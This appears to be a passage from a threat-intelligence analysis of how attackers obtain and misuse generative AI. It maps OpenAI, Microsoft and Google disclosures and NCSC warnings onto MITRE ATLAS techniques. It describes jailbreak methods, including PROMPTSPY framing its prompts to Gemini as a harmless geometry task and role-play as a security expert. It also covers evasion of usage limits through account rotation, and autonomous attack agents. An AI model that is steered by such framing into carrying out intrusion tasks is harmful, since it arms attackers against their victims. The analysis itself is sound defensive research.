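Even a corrected count would be a poor guide to how common the technique is. ATLAS case studies are examples, some submitted by users, and most of the recent ones are exercises. Of the 38 numbered from AML.CS0030 to AML.CS0067, 11 are incidents. One incident among three tagged cases is about the same proportion, so it doesn't suggest that criminals use generative AI less than other techniques. MITRE also records some relevant cases in ATT&CK, such as the Mexican government breach.

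## What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google report about misuse of their models

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google publish threat-intelligence reports on some of the misuse they find. The reports describe activity that the ATLAS case studies mostly leave out, such as known hacking groups asking a chatbot for help with phishing emails.

### The first disclosures

Microsoft and OpenAI published joint findings on five state-linked groups on 14 February 2024. Microsoft, which tracks more than 300 threat actors, already knew some of the infrastructure these five used. Microsoft writes in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it identified activity from that infrastructure and shared it with OpenAI. OpenAI then closed the groups' accounts, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

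| Group | Link | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging, basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding think tanks and experts, drafting likely phishing content, understanding known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, app and web code, ways for malware to avoid detection |
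| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, scripts, likely phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, research on intelligence agencies, fixing code |

Any office worker or programmer might make many of these requests. Microsoft also reports that the model refused Salmon Typhoon's request for help with potentially malicious code.

Neither company thought AI had made the groups much more dangerous. Microsoft had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques, and no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with earlier tests of GPT-4, in which the model offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could already do with public, non-AI tools.

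At least one of the five groups used AI again after the bans. Forest Blizzard overlaps with the group that other researchers call APT28, and by mid-2025 APT28 was attacking Ukraine with LAMEHUG, which Google appears to track as PROMPTSTEAL. LAMEHUG got its commands from another company's open-weight model, so OpenAI couldn't have stopped the attacks by closing an account.

### Microsoft's names for techniques

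Microsoft also offered nine technique names and said it was working with MITRE to add them to ATT&CK or ATLAS. Each name describes a familiar task done with the help of a language model, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" or "LLM-supported social engineering". The list omits two labels that Microsoft used in its profiles of the Chinese groups, one for translation and one for commands run after a break-in.

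None of the names covers how an attacker gets a model. The closest is "LLM-advised resource development", but Microsoft defines that as using a model to build tools and plan operations.

MITRE created its ATT&CK entry "Artificial Intelligence" 26 days after Microsoft's post. The uses it lists are so similar to Microsoft's that the post probably influenced it. MITRE's later entry "Query Public AI Services" covers much the same behaviour as Microsoft's "LLM-informed reconnaissance".

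Microsoft published further research in March 2026 on what it calls "AI as tradecraft". Its lawsuit over Storm-2139 is more unusual because it concerns the trade in access to generative AI.

### What OpenAI finds on its own service

OpenAI regularly reports misuse of its models, and many of the cases have little to do with breaking into computers. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covered ten cases, four of which probably originated in China. The others included a likely Cambodian scam that offered people paid online tasks, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and influence campaigns with possible links to Russia and Iran.

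OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, has eight case-study headings, of which three are about scams, four about covert influence operations and one about "virtual targeting". None of the headings mentions malware or intrusion. AML.T0016.002 fits these cases loosely at best. MITRE lists five uses, including phishing and deepfakes, but having a chatbot write propaganda articles is neither of those.

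OpenAI's most useful finding for this sub-technique is that attackers often use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes two operations, apparently from China, that used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American lab. One was apparently conducting surveillance, and the other was producing anti-American articles in Spanish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after OpenAI had disrupted it and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

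Banning an attacker is less effective when they may already have an account with another provider. An analyst who knows that an attacker had ChatGPT can apply AML.T0016.002, but the tag doesn't show how many models the attacker had, and OpenAI can investigate only activity on its own services.

### What Google finds

Google can often see more of an attack because, besides running Gemini, it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) also tracks hackers who use other companies' models. Google publishes the results every few months.

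Google's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting. Some requests are more specialised. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a network of relay devices that hide where attacks come from. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws). Another group, looking for weaknesses in router software, told Gemini to act as a security expert. Google classes such role-play as a simple jailbreak.

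Google also found attackers getting anonymous access to premium models on a large scale. They use relay software and automated sign-ups, exploit free trials and rotate through accounts to get round usage limits.

Two of the cases in the May report involve more than a chatbot conversation. One is PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET first identified. It is an Android backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a phone. It converts the phone's screen contents to text and sends them to Gemini with a goal. Gemini returns the places to tap or swipe, and the malware carries out the gestures. To get past Gemini's safety filters, the prompt gives it a harmless role and presents the task as a geometry problem. Google disabled the assets involved and says it has found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

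The other case is a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. Criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool, but they still needed a valid login. Google told the maker, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't believe the model was Gemini.

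By September, Google was reporting attacks carried out largely by AI agents. CyberInsider describes one in which a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a November attack that Google believes was the first with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The attackers' system, which Google calls exploit_agent, monitors widely used software for security fixes. It identifies the flaw behind each fix, writes an exploit and runs it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. People still built and started the system, and a configuration file included a Russian-language note showing the user where to put the API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online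 service.

### Three operations in ATLAS terms

Unlike ATLAS, the companies do not distinguish between obtaining a model and using it when they report these operations. The tags below classify three of the operations by MITRE's definitions.

| Operation | Obtaining the model | Using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson Sandstorm's phishing emails | Access to OpenAI's service: AML.T0016.002 | Phishing (AML.T0052), if the group sent them |
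| PROMPTSPY | Access to Gemini through API keys: AML.T0016.002 | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) |
| AI services in a victim's cloud | Valid Accounts for the way in, then AML.T0016.002 | Unclear |

OpenAI could see Crimson Sandstorm asking its models to write emails, but those requests don't show what happened to the emails afterwards. An analyst can therefore confidently tag the group's access to the model, but needs evidence from a recipient's inbox to tag phishing.

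PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini keys remotely, so they may have obtained access many times. If Google blocks one key, the malware can keep working with another. Depending on how the operators get the keys, a tag for stolen or newly created accounts could also apply.

SecurityBrief US describes the cloud intrusion from Google's September report. The intruder got in with an exposed GitHub access token, then switched on the victim's enterprise AI services, set up tools for reaching the models and requested more graphics hardware to run AI workloads. Obtaining AI seems to have been a large part of the aim, but an analyst who followed MITRE's tagging of LLMjacking would not apply AML.T0016.002 here either.

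Agent-based attacks are harder to tag. exploit_agent combines frontier models with models on the attackers' own machines, so the attackers obtained models in at least two ways. An analyst could tag the software that directs these models as either Software Tools (AML.T0016.001) or AML.T0016.002.

In their 2024 posts, Microsoft names both MITRE catalogues but gives no technique numbers, and OpenAI mentions neither catalogue. AML.T0016.002 didn't exist then. Google describes PROMPTSPY and the zero-day without ATLAS numbers, and for attacks on AI software it uses categories from its own Secure AI Framework. Counting these operations alongside the ATLAS case studies therefore requires tagging them by hand.

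### How far to trust the reports

OpenAI and Google have good evidence of what attackers typed into their services but know much less about what resulted. Google, for example, saw propagandists use AI to draft articles and other material, but hadn't found that material in circulation.

When attackers use a model Google doesn't own, Google has to infer how they used it from what they leave behind. The script for the zero-day had long teaching-style comments, a tidy textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error of a kind that language models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss. This makes it plausible that a model found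 the flaw too, though I am less confident of that than that a model wrote the script.

Providers see even less misuse when attackers run models privately. At a conference in November 2026, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers were getting good results from older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards "are easy to overcome" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). If a banned user moves to a model like this, OpenAI will have one fewer case to report, but the amount of misuse will stay the same.

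The companies also choose which cases to publish. Four of the ten operations in one OpenAI report were probably Chinese, but we can't use that figure to estimate China's share of all misuse. There is also no count of the attackers the companies failed to notice.

Commercial interests could lead the companies to understate or overstate the threat. In 2024 it suited OpenAI to find that GPT-4 gave attackers little help. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published in November as a companion post to the company's report, promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini against autonomous attacks. These interests don't make the findings false, but the broad claims about the state of the threat deserve more suspicion than the technical details, which other researchers can sometimes check.

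### New abilities, or speed and scale

The companies have revised their views on how much AI helps attackers, but at different paces. In October 2025, OpenAI's view was still close to the joint position from 2024. The attackers it had caught were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster and make fewer mistakes.

Google broke with this view a month later, when its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers were using malware that changes its behaviour as it runs. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out in February and made more modest claims, mostly about productivity gains in research, social engineering and malware development. The zero-day followed in May, and in November Google called the fully automated attack a critical inflection point. The incidents behind these announcements have become more serious, although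 Google announces turning points often.

According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That is a large rise, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws AI had found. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, so in this case AI had mainly increased the number of attempts.

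The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says AI has mostly increased the speed and scale of attacks. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson reports that the agency believed attackers had become faster, more persistent and cheaper to run because they combined automated hacking frameworks with open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the NCSC had seen.

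The rise seems to have been recent. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes without a comparable rise in attacks. Johnson and Martin give no figure for the NCSC's "marked rise", so it is hard to compare with Google's counts.

These frameworks are programs, built for security testing, that let a model operate hacking tools. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the tools these agents use offer "no new capability" to a typical attacker. But the agency also says the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability" because they work quickly, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failure.

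Those two statements are compatible if "new" can mean either new to the world or new to a particular attacker. CrowdStrike's Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker asked a model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a website's database. Security specialists have known about such flaws for decades, but an attacker who couldn't have found one unaided can now use a model to break in.

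Google made a similar point about weaker attackers in September, as reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). AI's speed can also make attackers more dangerous. A company that installs security fixes within a week may have been safe enough when attackers needed two weeks to write an exploit, but it isn't safe from an AI system that starts writing one as soon as the fix is released.

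The evidence for abilities that nobody had before is thinner, and the strongest of it comes from tests. On 1 December, a week after its warning about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The December warning was about what the best models can do in a laboratory, whereas the November one was about attacks on real organisations, many of which involved cheap open models. Attackers only need to obtain a model as good as those tested to use the same abilities in real attacks.
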